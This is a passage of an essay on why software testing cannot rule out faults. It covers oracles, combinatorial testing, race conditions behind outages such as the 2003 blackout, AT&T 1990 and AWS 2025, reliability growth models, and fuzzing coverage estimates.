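Every calculation so far assumes that the tester can recognise a wrong answer. For the four-second test of a 32-bit function, someone has to produce 4.3 billion correct answers for comparison. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if no oracle (a way to check its answers) exists, or if using one would be too difficult in practice. Such programs are common, because people often write a program to find out something they do not know. A second program can supply answers to compare with the first program's, but its programmers may make the same mistake.

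Scientific software is especially prone to this problem. Symons and Horner discuss nbody6, a program that simulates how bodies move under one another's gravity. About 10,000 operations in its 30,000 lines mix numbers stored with different precision. The results changed when Horner removed the mixing, but that alone does not establish which version is more accurate. Symons and Horner also cite a 1997 study by Les Hatton of about fifteen scientific programs, each with at least 50,000 lines. The results were accurate to at most one significant digit, but a scientist who saw more digits on the screen would have no obvious reason to distrust them.

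Testers don't always need to know the correct answer in advance. A crash is plainly a failure, as when Java's binary search computed a negative position and stopped with an error message. Bloch notes that the same mistake in C has unpredictable results, which could include a plausible wrong answer. Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. If a binary search returns a position, the tester can check whether the value is there, but if it reports that the value is absent, the tester may have to look through the whole array.

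### Testing combinations of conditions

The huge numbers at the start of this section count every possible combination of inputs, but a failure may depend on only one or two inputs. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) describes a device with 20 inputs, each with ten possible settings. Testing all 10²⁰ combinations would take more than 3,000 years at a billion a second. Yet many real faults resemble one in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012), which caused a failure when the altitude adjustment was at 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. Testing every pair of settings would find this fault whatever the other inputs were.

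*Combinatorial testing* uses each test to cover many small combinations at once. Ten on/off switches have 1,024 combined settings. There are 120 ways to choose three of the switches, and any three have eight combined settings, which makes 960 three-switch combinations to cover. Each test covers 120 of them. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* gives a set of 13 tests that covers all 960. For the device with 20 inputs, Kuhn and colleagues report that one tool covers every pair of settings in 180 tests, and they estimate that about 20,000 tests would cover every group of four.

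Kuhn and his colleagues examined 329 error reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data, and compared them with earlier studies of medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. No failure needed more than six conditions at once. Among 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to analyse, testing all pairs of conditions would have detected 97 per cent of the reported flaws, and the most complicated flaw needed four conditions. Some famous failures needed only one. A zero in a database field disabled the warship USS Yorktown by causing a division by zero that crashed its network. NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, also gives a maximum of six on its page *Our Research Program*, based on thousands of failure reports.

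If every fault in a system depends on at most six inputs, and each input has only a few values, testing all combinations of six is as good as exhaustive testing. Kuhn and colleagues say that nobody can know such a limit in advance. Failure reports cannot establish it because they mostly contain the faults that are easiest to trigger. Suppose users choose all 20 settings at random. A fault that needs two particular settings causes a failure in one run in 100, while a fault that needs eight causes one in 100 million. In 10,000 runs, the first would cause about 100 failures, and the second would have a one in 10,000 chance of causing any. Even if the program contained equal numbers of both kinds, the reports would almost certainly include only the simpler kind. The medical-device figures may have a similar bias, since 233 of the 342 recalls lacked enough information to count the conditions,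 and complicated failures are probably the hardest to describe.

Kuhn and colleagues found some evidence against there being many complicated hidden faults. Failures in the released products they examined were easier to trigger than failures during development. They had expected failures after release to need rarer combinations, in line with Gray's conjecture about Heisenbugs. The finding supports using combinatorial testing to prevent most of the failures that users will meet, even though such testing cannot show that no fault remains.

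The method also depends on the values testers choose. Kuhn and colleagues recommend dividing a wide range of values into classes and testing one value from each, on the assumption that the program treats all members of a class alike. A very long array and a value in its upper half are enough to trigger Bloch's fault. But a tester who divided arrays into "empty", "short" and "long", and used 10,000 entries for the long case, could try every combination and never find it. Kuhn and colleagues add that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events.

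### Is software a special case?

Symons and Horner believe that the number of paths through a program makes scientific software fundamentally different from older scientific methods. A scientist who uses no software, they argue, can estimate errors from a random sample, often of only about 100 measurements. This method fails for software, in their view, because statistical theory relies on random variables, which cannot represent conditional branching. The only alternative they see is to test every path. They conclude that part of the error distribution will remain unknowable in any science that relies on programs longer than a few hundred lines.

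The statistical step is the least convincing part of the argument. An attendant who checks 3,000 randomly chosen fees can estimate what proportion are wrong without knowing how many paths the program has. Whether a randomly chosen fee is wrong is a random variable, however many conditions the program used to calculate it. Symons and Horner (2019) consider a similar method called soak testing, in which engineers run a program for a long time under ordinary conditions and analyse the errors. They object that the resulting statistics describe observed behaviour and cannot fully characterise the software behind it. This is a good objection to using soak testing to locate faults, but it has little force against using it to estimate how often the program fails in ordinary use.

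The same paper tries to prove that no method could verify all software even without Turing's obstacle. The proof requires an arithmetic program to be checked separately against each of the infinitely many mathematical structures that obey a basic set of arithmetical rules. A reviewer objected that many of these structures lie outside what people normally mean by arithmetic. Symons and Horner answered that nothing in principle prevents a specification from including them. They accept that testers can verify arithmetic over a small range of numbers, and that probably no practising researcher in the field is looking for a method that could verify all software.

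The philosophers Nicola Angius and Giuseppe Primiero both published replies to the 2014 paper. Angius (2014), in *Computational idealizations in software intensive science*, accepts that paper's main argument but denies that the limit is unique to software. He compares the untested paths to the problem of induction. A physicist cannot test a law at every place and time either, and must generalise from a finite number of observations. Primiero is more sympathetic and treats the number of paths as a measure of uncertainty about what a program will do.

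In *Reply to Angius and Primiero on Software Intensive Science*, Horner and Symons (2014) responded to Primiero that the number of paths is often definite, and that the uncertainty comes partly from having no procedure to map the errors. They conceded to Angius that some tools work well within their domain. Static analysers examine a program without running it and detect certain classes of error, but they cannot account for values that emerge only when the program runs. Model checkers test a model of the program, so their results apply to the model. Angius thinks physics has the same difficulty, since physicists also reason about a model and then have to ask whether it fits the world.

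Angius is right that software is not unique in having many untested cases, since a beam can carry infinitely many different loads and engineers test only a few. But those engineers can rely on the continuity that Parnas described, which programs lack even between neighbouring inputs that follow the same path. So Symons and Horner have a point about software, although it depends less on the number of paths than on how little we can infer from a correct result for one input about the next.

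## How interactions between coupled parts hide faults

Testers can check every part of a system and still miss a fault that lies between the parts. Suppose the supermarket opens a second entrance to its car park and puts up a sign showing how many spaces are free. Each entrance barrier runs these steps when it lets a car in:

```
n = free
n = n - 1
free = n
```

Each of a car park's two entrance barriers works correctly on its own. But if 40 spaces are free and a car arrives at each entrance at the same moment, both barriers may read 40, subtract one and store 39. The count has then fallen by only one although two cars have come in, so the sign will show one space too many until someone resets it.

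This is a race condition, the kind of fault behind many Heisenbugs. The barriers' six steps can happen in 20 different orders, and the count is right only in the two orders where one barrier finishes before the other starts. Cars rarely arrive within the same few thousandths of a second, so the sign is nearly always correct, and ordinary tests keep repeating those two orders.

Longer processes have far more possible orders. Two processes of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways, which is the number of ways to choose 20 of the 40 places for the first process's steps. Three such processes can interleave in about 6 × 10²⁶ ways. Many of these orders give the same result, since two steps can conflict only if they use the same data. But testers usually can't choose the order, because the operating system controls which process runs next.

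Electronic Design's *The Limits of Testing in Safe Systems* describes a small program in which two processes each add one to a shared number ten times, starting from zero. The result is 20 if the processes never interfere, and it can be as low as 2, although the minimum appears to be 10. Teachers used the program for years without fully understanding it before a student spotted the mistake. In the article's 10,000 test runs, the result was always between 10 and 20. To get 2, the first process reads 0 and pauses while the second makes nine additions. The first then stores 1, which erases all nine. The second reads this 1 for its last addition and pauses while the first makes its other nine, and then the second stores 2. A tool that systematically searches the possible orders can find one that ends in 2 immediately.

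A fault may also cause a failure only when two unusual conditions occur at once. Suppose the conditions are independent and each is present in one second in every 100,000. They coincide in one second in ten billion, or about once in 317 years at a single site. A company that tried the system at one site for ten years would have about a 3 per cent chance of seeing the failure. Across 10,000 sites, the failure would happen about every 12 days.

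The assumption that the two conditions are independent is doubtful. If heavy traffic tends to cause both, so that the second is present half the time when the first is, they coincide every 200,000 seconds, or once every 2.3 days at a single site. Connected parts often share causes, so multiplying their separate probabilities can make a failure look far rarer than it is.

### Tight coupling and interactive complexity

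The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He described systems by two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in sequences that nobody planned, and that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. *Tight coupling* means that a change in one part quickly affects others, leaving little slack to intervene. Steps have to follow a fixed order, delays do damage, and operators can't easily substitute one part or method for another.

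At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel indicated only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators believed the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling water while the reactor was losing coolant. Perrow thought complexity and tight coupling could occur separately. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department seldom stops the others.

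The car park is loosely coupled as long as the sign is only a guide for drivers, who can see for themselves when no space is left. If the count controlled the barriers, the same fault could let in a car with nowhere to park. That car might then block the ramp and trap everyone behind it.

Perrow concluded that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident in which several small failures interact. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

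### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, a race condition contributed to a blackout across much of north-eastern North America. The fault was in XA/21, the GE Energy control-room system that the Ohio utility FirstEnergy used to monitor its grid. In The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), the GE manager Mike Unum explained that a coding error allowed two processes to write to the same data structure at once, but only within a window of a few milliseconds. That afternoon, an unusual combination of events and alarms on the grid triggered the fault, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

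The last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. According to *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, FirstEnergy had nothing to detect a failure of the alarms themselves. Unprocessed events piled up until the main server failed at 14:41. The backup server took over the alarm program, which was still stalled, and failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server and believed they had fixed it, but the alarms stayed frozen.

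Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and switched off. The operators saw no alarms and discounted telephone calls warning of trouble. Other lines had to carry the extra load and failed in turn. About 50 million people lost power, and *The 2003 Northeast Blackout* (2008) attributes at least 11 deaths and an estimated $6 billion in costs to the outage.

GE's engineers took about eight weeks to find the fault in roughly a million lines of alarm software. They reproduced it only by adding delays to the program while they fed it alarms. The company then sent a patch to more than 100 utilities.

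Unum told The Register that XA/21 had run for more than three million hours without anything triggering the fault. That figure, which comes from the manufacturer, equals about 342 years of operation, but less than three and a half years each if spread evenly over 100 utilities. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before, although FirstEnergy said it had never failed in this way. A grid in trouble produces the most alarms, so hours of quiet operation are probably weak evidence of how the program behaves when operators need it most.

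The fault was one of several causes of the blackout. GE Energy (2004) objected to reports that blamed its software, and pointed out that operators still had access to accurate information. The Register reports that investigators mostly blamed FirstEnergy's poor communications, inadequate training and failure to trim trees. But the alarm failure removed the warning that might have led operators to act before the other mistakes mattered so much.

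### The AT&T collapse of 1990

In Ohio, the backup server inherited the stalled program, while on AT&T's long-distance telephone network the backup processors had the same fault as the ones they replaced. *AT&T Crash Statement* (Kemp, 1990) reproduces the company's official report on the network's collapse on 15 January 1990. At about 14:30, a minor hardware problem caused a switch in New York to stop taking new calls for four to six seconds while it recovered, a routine pause that callers would not normally notice. The connected switches recorded it as out of service. When the New York switch began sending calls again, they started to update their records.

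During this update, a fault left a processor in each receiving switch vulnerable for several seconds. If two calls from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other, they damaged the processor's data. The processor then shut down to restart, and a duplicate took over. Another closely spaced pair of calls disabled the duplicate, which cut the switch off from the signalling network. The same failure spread to processors in other switches.

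Burke (1995), in *All Circuits are Busy Now*, traces the fault to one misplaced instruction. If a second message arrived before the program had dealt with the first, the program should have skipped the status update and processed the message. But the programmer had used a `break` instruction, which in C skipped the message processing as well. The program went straight to a later step, which overwrote data it still needed.

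Burke, who wrote his account as a student, says the New York switch was approaching its load limit. AT&T attributed the problem to hardware and reported that traffic that day was lighter than on a normal Monday. But Burke's explanation of the code does fit the company's account of two calls arriving almost together.

AT&T had installed the faulty program in all its switches in mid-December, after rigorous laboratory tests. The program was meant to give the switches quicker access to a backup signalling network. It ran for about a month, including the Christmas season, before the collapse. Sims (1990), in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*, reported that many of the network's 114 switching stations froze and about half of long-distance calls failed for much of the afternoon and night.

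Standard recovery procedures did not work. Engineers eventually steadied the network by suspending traffic on the backup signalling links, which reduced the flow of messages to the affected processors. They cleared the last link at 23:30 and went back to the old program the next day. They did all this before they found the fault, reproduced it in a laboratory and corrected it.

### The Amazon outage of 2025

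Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, had a similar collapse on 19 and 20 October 2025. Programs find AWS's database DynamoDB by looking up its address in DNS, the internet's directory. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that a program called the Planner regularly drew up new sets of addresses. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently put the latest set into the directory, so that the directory would stay up to date if one copy broke down.

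Before starting, each Enactor checked that its set was newer than the one in use. Shortly before midnight, one Enactor ran into unusually long delays. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* attributes the start of the trouble to contention among the three Enactors for a lock, a device that lets only one process at a time use a shared resource. During the delay, a second Enactor installed a much newer set of addresses and started deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new set with its own older one, because its check was out of date. The clean-up deleted this old set, which left DynamoDB's main address in the region empty and the records in a state that no Enactor could repair.

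Engineers restored the addresses by hand after two hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption continued for almost twelve more hours. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, has to renew a short-term "lease" on each physical machine before it can start new servers there. Many leases had expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. EC2 then tried to renew so many at once that attempts timed out, and each timeout added more work to the queue.

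AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers limited incoming requests and restarted some of the machines that managed the leases. By then EC2 had a backlog of network settings to send out, so new servers started without working connections. This made health checks alternate between pass and fail on AWS's load balancers, which distribute requests among servers. The load balancers removed healthy capacity as a result, until engineers turned off the automatic removal. CNN's *How a tiny bug spiraled into a massive outage* (2025) reports that people could not order food, use mobile banking or communicate with hospital networks.

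AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove, and new tests of how EC2 recovers its leases. Fixing only the race condition would have left the weakness in EC2, which another long DynamoDB interruption could expose.

### Why repair is harder

Repairing one part can break another that depends on its faulty behaviour. The original car park program never charges more than €48, because it ignores whole days. Suppose the programmer of the payment terminal notices this and makes the terminal reject any larger fee as a mistake. When someone corrects the fee program, a driver who stays 25 hours owes €50, the terminal rejects the payment and the barrier stays down. The repair passes every test of the fee program, and the terminal works as it did before.

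Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a failure of this kind on 18 November 2025. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes how engineers were gradually improving the way a database handled permissions. The change made a routine query return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of a file sent to every machine on the network. The file was now larger than the traffic-routing software allowed, and the software failed. A new file went out every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers first suspected an attack.

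Recovery depends on code and procedures that operators seldom use. AT&T's fault was in the instructions for handling a switch that had just come back into service. In Ohio, only a complete restart of the control system would have brought back the alarms. FirstEnergy's staff considered one but decided against it, because the grid was already precarious and the operators would have had even less information during the restart. At AWS, engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before continuing the recovery.

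On 12 November 2026, a Microsoft outage cut most affected users off from their email for almost 24 hours. According to the company's explanation, quoted at length in ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026), one cause was a fault in a fix for the servers that direct traffic to Microsoft 365. The fault could make processes queue for a lock until a server stopped responding. The fix had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Load tests had missed the fault because they used different traffic and ran mostly on machines with fewer processor cores, where the queues were less severe.

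About 15 hours before the outage, the Teams service switched to these servers from a separate set that Microsoft kept as an alternative. Nearly 14 per cent of their capacity was already out of use for an unrelated reason. At the busiest time of day in the US, servers began to fail, and Microsoft's systems sent the failed servers' traffic to the rest. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of the servers in North America were unresponsive at the worst point.

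IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* explains that restarting the servers was not enough, because they faced a backlog of requests and stopped responding again. Microsoft's usual tools could not quickly undo a change made months earlier, so engineers had to write a new update, install it on groups of servers and gradually restore traffic.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

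These cases support Perrow's warning that safety devices can add dangerous interactions. The race at AWS could not have happened with a single Enactor. Microsoft had alternative servers to move Teams to, and the move overloaded them. But redundancy also prevents many failures, and those attract no attention, so a collection of famous outages can't show whether redundancy does more harm than good.

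Perrow also doubted that one organisation could meet the demands of both tight coupling and interactive complexity, which he thought conflicted. Tight coupling requires operators to follow orders quickly and without argument, while interactive complexity requires people close to the problem to investigate it and use their own judgement.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, all of which did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. These "high-reliability organisations" trained constantly, checked one another's work and encouraged people to report their own mistakes. On a carrier, orders normally came down the ranks, but in an emergency authority could pass to whoever knew most about the problem.

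The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He had expected the record to favour the high-reliability view, but he found many near-accidents that fitted Perrow's better. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and someone stopped them before they left the ground.

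The two sides are partly making different claims. Perrow argued that some accident must eventually happen, but he gave no rate and no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling. A long safe record therefore can't refute him, although it can show that accidents are rare enough to accept. The Berkeley research is evidence about how often accidents happen. It applies best to work that crews repeat every day, such as landing aircraft, and less well to events like the loss of thousands of leases at once, for which AWS's engineers had no procedure.

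Perrow's claim does not imply that any particular accident was unavoidable. Indranil Gupta, a computer scientist, told CNN that large outages "just happen" and that nothing can be done to avoid them. In The Register's coverage of the 2003 blackout, by contrast, Peter Neumann, who had followed computer failures for many years, complained that the makers of critical systems ignored a large body of research on building robust software. Both could be right, since better methods can remove many of these faults without removing all. But Gupta's remark is too fatalistic about any single case, because AWS could have had each Enactor check again just before it replaced the addresses.

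Engineers can also look for such interactions through *fault injection*, which means deliberately stopping a part, slowing it down or making it return wrong answers to see how the rest of the system responds. Electronic Design recommends it for checking whether recovery procedures start correctly and failures stay contained. Netflix popularized a version called "chaos engineering". From about 2010, its program Chaos Monkey shut down randomly chosen servers in the live service during working hours, when engineers were there to respond. The shutdowns made recovery code run regularly, which it otherwise would not.

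The method can't practically cover every combination of faults in a large system. Suppose a company has 200 services, each of which can stop, slow down or return wrong answers, and each experiment takes ten minutes. Trying all 600 single faults takes about four days. Trying every pair of faults in different services takes 3.4 years, and every group of three takes 674 years. The timing of faults adds more cases. If engineers had stopped one of AWS's three Enactors, the other two would probably have carried on, as AWS had designed them to. To expose the race condition, the engineers would have had to delay one Enactor long enough for another to finish its work and start deleting old plans.

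Choosing targets at random can reveal interactions that nobody predicted, but someone still has to decide what kinds of trouble to cause. For example, AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond successfully. During the 2025 outage, the system did respond, but with invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers. An experiment that simply switched the account-checking system off would have shown that the bypass worked.

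## Why debugging yields less as it goes on

Debugging by field use removes the frequent faults first. A fault that causes a failure every day will almost certainly be noticed within a week, but one that causes a failure every ten years has a 90 per cent chance of causing none in the first year. Most of the faults that remain after long use therefore cause failures only rarely. These take the longest to find, and repairing one makes little difference to how often the program fails.

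### A program with thirty faults

Suppose a program starts with 30 faults. On average, ten of them each cause one failure per 100 hours of running, ten cause one per 10,000 hours, and ten cause one per million hours. The developers repair each fault as soon as it causes a failure, and they add no new ones. A fault with a failure rate of *r* per hour then has a probability of e^(−*rt*) of surviving *t* hours. After 1,000 hours, each of the ten most frequent faults has a 1 in 22,000 chance of remaining, each of the middle ten has a 90 per cent chance, and each of the rarest ten has a 99.9 per cent chance.

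| Hours of running | Faults left, on average | Failures per hour | Mean time to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.101 | 10 hours |
| 1,000 | 19.0 | 0.00092 | 1,090 hours |
| 10,000 | 13.6 | 0.00038 | 2,650 hours |
| 100,000 | 9.0 | 0.0000091 | 110,000 hours |

In the first 1,000 hours, the developers repair about 11 of the 30 faults, which cuts the failure rate 110-fold. In the next 1,000 hours, they can expect to find fewer than one of the 19 that remain. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) describes two effects that reinforce each other. As a program improves, developers wait longer for the next failure to reveal a fault, and that fault is usually one that causes failures less often. Here, repairing one of the middle ten faults lowers the failure rate by a hundredth as much as repairing one of the ten that cause failures most often.

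Reducing the rate by another factor of 100 takes about 99,000 more hours, which is over eleven years on one machine. If 10,000 customers each use the program for ten hours a week, together they reach that total within a week. Widely used software can therefore become reliable much faster than software with few users, if customers report the failures and install the repairs.

### Diminishing returns in real records

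Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in test records from a command-and-control system. They estimated its mean time to failure after the 40th failure and after every tenth failure up to the 130th. Over that period, the program's total running time grew almost twelvefold, from 6,380 seconds to 74,364, while its estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold, from about 289 seconds to 1,054. The last ten failures took five hours of running to find, and repairing the faults behind them added less than three minutes to the mean time to failure.

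These figures come from one program and one statistical model, but Littlewood reports diminishing returns in every set of data that his research centre had analysed. His other example, a system in operational use, still failed about once every 100 hours after several hundred failures and the resulting design changes. He could not tell from the record whether its failure rate would eventually approach zero or level off above zero, with bad repairs adding faults as fast as good repairs removed them.

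Faults differ greatly in how often they cause problems. In a study published in 1984, Adams used a large database of problem reports for IBM systems to estimate how long each fault would take, on average, to cause a problem, and sorted the faults of nine products into eight classes. The mean time was 19 months for the class that caused problems most often and 60,000 months, or 5,000 years, for the class that caused them least often. In every product, this rarest class was the largest, with between 31 and 34 per cent of the faults, while the most frequent class never had more than 1.1 per cent.

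A few frequent faults would cause most failures if nobody repaired anything. In Adams's first product, the two most frequent classes contained 1.9 per cent of the faults but, by his figures, would account for about two-thirds of all failures. The rarest third of the faults would account for less than 1 per cent.

Adams wanted to know whether customers should install repairs for faults that had not yet caused them trouble. He concluded that most of the benefit came from removing a relatively small number of frequent faults, which users found early in a product's life. Once customers had together used a product for some hundreds of months, he thought a typical customer would do better to install most later repairs only after encountering the problem.

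This resembles the Tandem study's advice about installing fixes, and Adams's figures help explain it. A customer who runs one machine for ten years has about a 0.2 per cent chance of a failure from any particular fault in the rarest class, whereas Capers Jones estimates that 7 per cent of repairs contain a new defect. Most of those defects would also rarely cause failures, but the customer has very little to gain from the repair.

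### Predicting reliability from past failures

*Reliability growth* is the fall in a program's failure rate as developers find and repair faults. A reliability growth model is a statistical method that uses the running times between successive failures to estimate how reliable the program is now and how reliable it will become with more debugging. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (Cusick, 2019) credits the first published models, from 1971 and 1972, to Jelinski and Moranda.

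Jelinski and Moranda assumed that a program starts with *N* faults, that each causes failures at the same rate *φ*, and that every repair succeeds. After *i* repairs the program's failure rate is (*N* − *i*) × *φ*, so each repair lowers it by the same amount. A statistician finds the values of *N* and *φ* that best fit the recorded failure times, then calculates how many faults remain and how soon the next failure should come.

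This model would give too optimistic a forecast for the program with thirty faults. In the first 1,000 hours, the developers would see about ten failures in quick succession, then perhaps one more after a long gap. The best fit to that record is about eleven equally frequent faults, with hardly any left, although 19 remain. Failures would slow down because the frequent faults had been fixed, but in the model they can slow down only because few faults of any kind are left.

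Littlewood and Verrall proposed a correction in 1973. They treated the failure rate after each repair as uncertain and described it with a probability distribution that shifts towards lower rates as repairs accumulate. A repair will probably improve the program, by a lot or hardly at all, but it may make it worse. Their model does not assume that faults are equally frequent or that their number is known. However, it still follows the general trend and cannot be used to check whether a particular repair was good.

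Many other models followed. Littlewood and Strigini say that none of them is accurate in all circumstances, and that nobody can choose the best one for a project in advance. They propose applying several models to the same failures as debugging proceeds, comparing each model's predictions with what happens next, and relying on those that have predicted well so far. They cite industrial projects in which reliability in operation confirmed the predictions made from tests.

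Those successes depended on tests that matched the operational profile. Littlewood adds that the debugging process must stay much the same, because a new team or new features can interrupt the trend. Even under good conditions, he thinks growth models can support only fairly modest reliability claims. They are also a poor guide to safety-critical programs, because the last repair may have introduced a serious fault. To be cautious, he would treat the repaired program as new and count only its running time since the repair.

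### A ceiling on the failure rate

Developers usually do not know how often the remaining faults will cause failures, and growth models become unreliable when they forecast far beyond the record. *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) derives a limit that avoids both problems and requires only an estimate of how many faults the program had at the start.

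If a fault of rate *r* is still present after *t* hours, it adds *r* to the program's failure rate. The probability that it is still present is e^(−*rt*), so its expected contribution is *r* × e^(−*rt*). This is small for a very frequent fault, which has almost certainly shown itself already, and for a very rare one, which seldom causes a failure. To find the worst case in between, Bishop and Bloomfield differentiate with respect to *r* and get e^(−*rt*) × (1 − *rt*), which is zero when *r* = 1/*t*. After 10,000 hours, then, the most troublesome fault is one that causes a failure every 10,000 hours on average. Its expected contribution is 1/(e*t*), and *N* faults together can contribute at most *N* times as much:

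```
expected failure rate after t hours ≤ N / (e × t)
```

With 100 faults and 10,000 hours of running, the limit is 0.0037 failures per hour, or one every 272 hours. Halving the initial number of faults lowers the limit as much as doubling the running time. Bishop and Bloomfield see this as a numerical justification for safety standards that require careful production methods and restrict software complexity.

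The formula can also be used to estimate how many faults were left in Littlewood and Strigini's command-and-control system. It implies that total running time can never exceed *N*/e times the mean time to failure. By the 130th failure, running time was about 70 times the mean time to failure, so *N*, the initial number of faults, must have been at least 190. If the testers had removed one fault per failure, at least 60 remained.

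Bishop and Bloomfield assume that removing one fault does not change how often the others cause failures, that the pattern of use stays the same, and that someone detects every failure and corrects its cause immediately. They argue that breaking these assumptions matters less over a long period. If customers begin to use the program in a new way, the failure rate may jump above the limit, but it should fall back once the new use has gone on long enough. A fault added by a bad repair has its own limit of 1/(e*t*), with time counted from the date of the repair, so after a long time it does little more harm than the fault it replaced.

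Poor diagnosis does more lasting harm. If developers need to see *d* failures before they can correct each fault, the limit is *d* times higher. This is a serious problem for race conditions, which may cause many failures before anyone can explain them. The car park's undercharging fault has no useful limit, because drivers never report the failures, so *d* is effectively infinite.

Bishop and Bloomfield compared the limit with several sets of records. In an experiment with three programs written to do the same job, with 31 distinct faults between them, most of the times between failures were longer than the predicted minimum. The one that fell far short came from a fault introduced by a correction. Telephone switches sometimes ran more than ten times longer between failures than the limit required, but did much worse when the manufacturer installed them at new sites. These comparisons support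 the theory's general shape more than its value for forecasting, because they relied on fault counts made in hindsight. For the telephone switches, Bishop and Bloomfield added 50% to the number of known faults.

The limit is usually pessimistic, because a program reaches it only if all its faults have the worst possible rate. In the program with thirty faults, the limit after 10,000 hours is 0.0011 failures per hour, about three times the actual rate. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that the limit is about four times the actual rate if the faults' rates are spread evenly over five powers of ten.

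### The 1/t law

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) independently reached a similar result in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, using methods from the physics of heat. They had presented it at a seminar in 1996, and later learned from a conference referee that Bishop and Bloomfield had published theirs.

Brady and colleagues also derive a ceiling on the failure rate, but they argue further that in large programs the rate stays close to *k*/*t* over a very wide range of running times *t*, where *k* is a constant smaller than the initial number of faults. The failure rate due to a single fault falls exponentially once *t* is much longer than the fault's mean time to failure. But a large program has faults of many different frequencies. As the more frequent ones disappear, less frequent ones become the main source of failures, so the total rate falls much more slowly.

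The program with thirty faults behaves roughly like this. Its failure rate multiplied by its running time is 0.9 after 1,000 hours, 3.8 after 10,000 and 0.9 after 100,000. The product would vary less if the faults were spread more evenly instead of falling into three groups.

Adams's table partly supports the law. If the law held exactly, his eight classes should contain similar numbers of faults, because each class is about three times as frequent as the one before. The two rarest classes are fairly similar, with 34 and 29 per cent of the faults in the first product, but the numbers then fall steeply as the faults become more frequent. Brady and colleagues call the agreement good. They also say that Adams misinterpreted his tables by treating the number of faults in each class as the number per unit of failure rate, although the classes have very different widths.

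Under the law, the number of faults found grows with the logarithm of running time, so each tenfold increase reveals about the same number of new faults, 2.3 times *k*. If 50 faults appeared in a program's first 1,000 hours of use and 20 in the next 9,000, the developers should expect about 20 more in the next 90,000.

According to Brady and colleagues, a team that keeps testing the same part of a program soon finds very little, but a new tester often finds several important faults quickly, because they try different inputs, for which the program has had little testing. They therefore advise companies to have several testers work at the same time rather than one after another. They also warn that rarely used code causes as many failures as frequently used code of the same size and initial quality. If users run a routine a hundred times less often, its faults have a hundred times fewer chances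 to cause failures, but the developers have also had a hundred times fewer chances to find them.

### Estimating what a fuzzer has missed

*Fuzzing* is automatic testing with very large numbers of random or mutated inputs. The fuzzer AFL, for example, makes random changes to sample files, runs a program on them, and records which path the program follows for each file and whether it crashes. If AFL runs for a week without a crash, the testers need a way to judge how much it has missed.

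*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies a method from ecology to software testing. Ecologists who collect insects in a rainforest never catch every species, but they can estimate how many they have missed from the number of species they have caught only once. Böhme treats each test input as an insect and each kind of program behaviour as a species. He estimates the chance that the next input will show a new behaviour by dividing the number of behaviours seen exactly once by the number of inputs so far, a method named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

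Suppose a car park attendant records the length of 3,000 stays, rounded up to whole hours, and six of those lengths occur only once. Any of those six cars would have added a new length to the record if it had arrived last, but none of the other 2,994 would have. The next car therefore has about a 6 in 3,000, or 1 in 500, chance of staying for a length not yet recorded, perhaps 25 hours.

Böhme ran AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images. After 12 hours AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had occurred only once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about one in 140,000. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred once, and the estimate had fallen to about one in 1.3 million. The expected wait for a new path had risen from about a minute and a half to 15 minutes. AFL found no crash in a week.

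A previously unseen crash would count as new behaviour, so the same figure is an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one. The estimate limits only the rate at which the fuzzer's inputs will expose faults, so Böhme goes too far in replying to Dijkstra that testing can show that bugs are absent "with a certain likelihood". As Böhme notes, the estimate also applies only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. A fuzzer that produced only short arrays could give a tiny estimate for Java's old binary search, which would still fail on an array of 1.5 billion entries.

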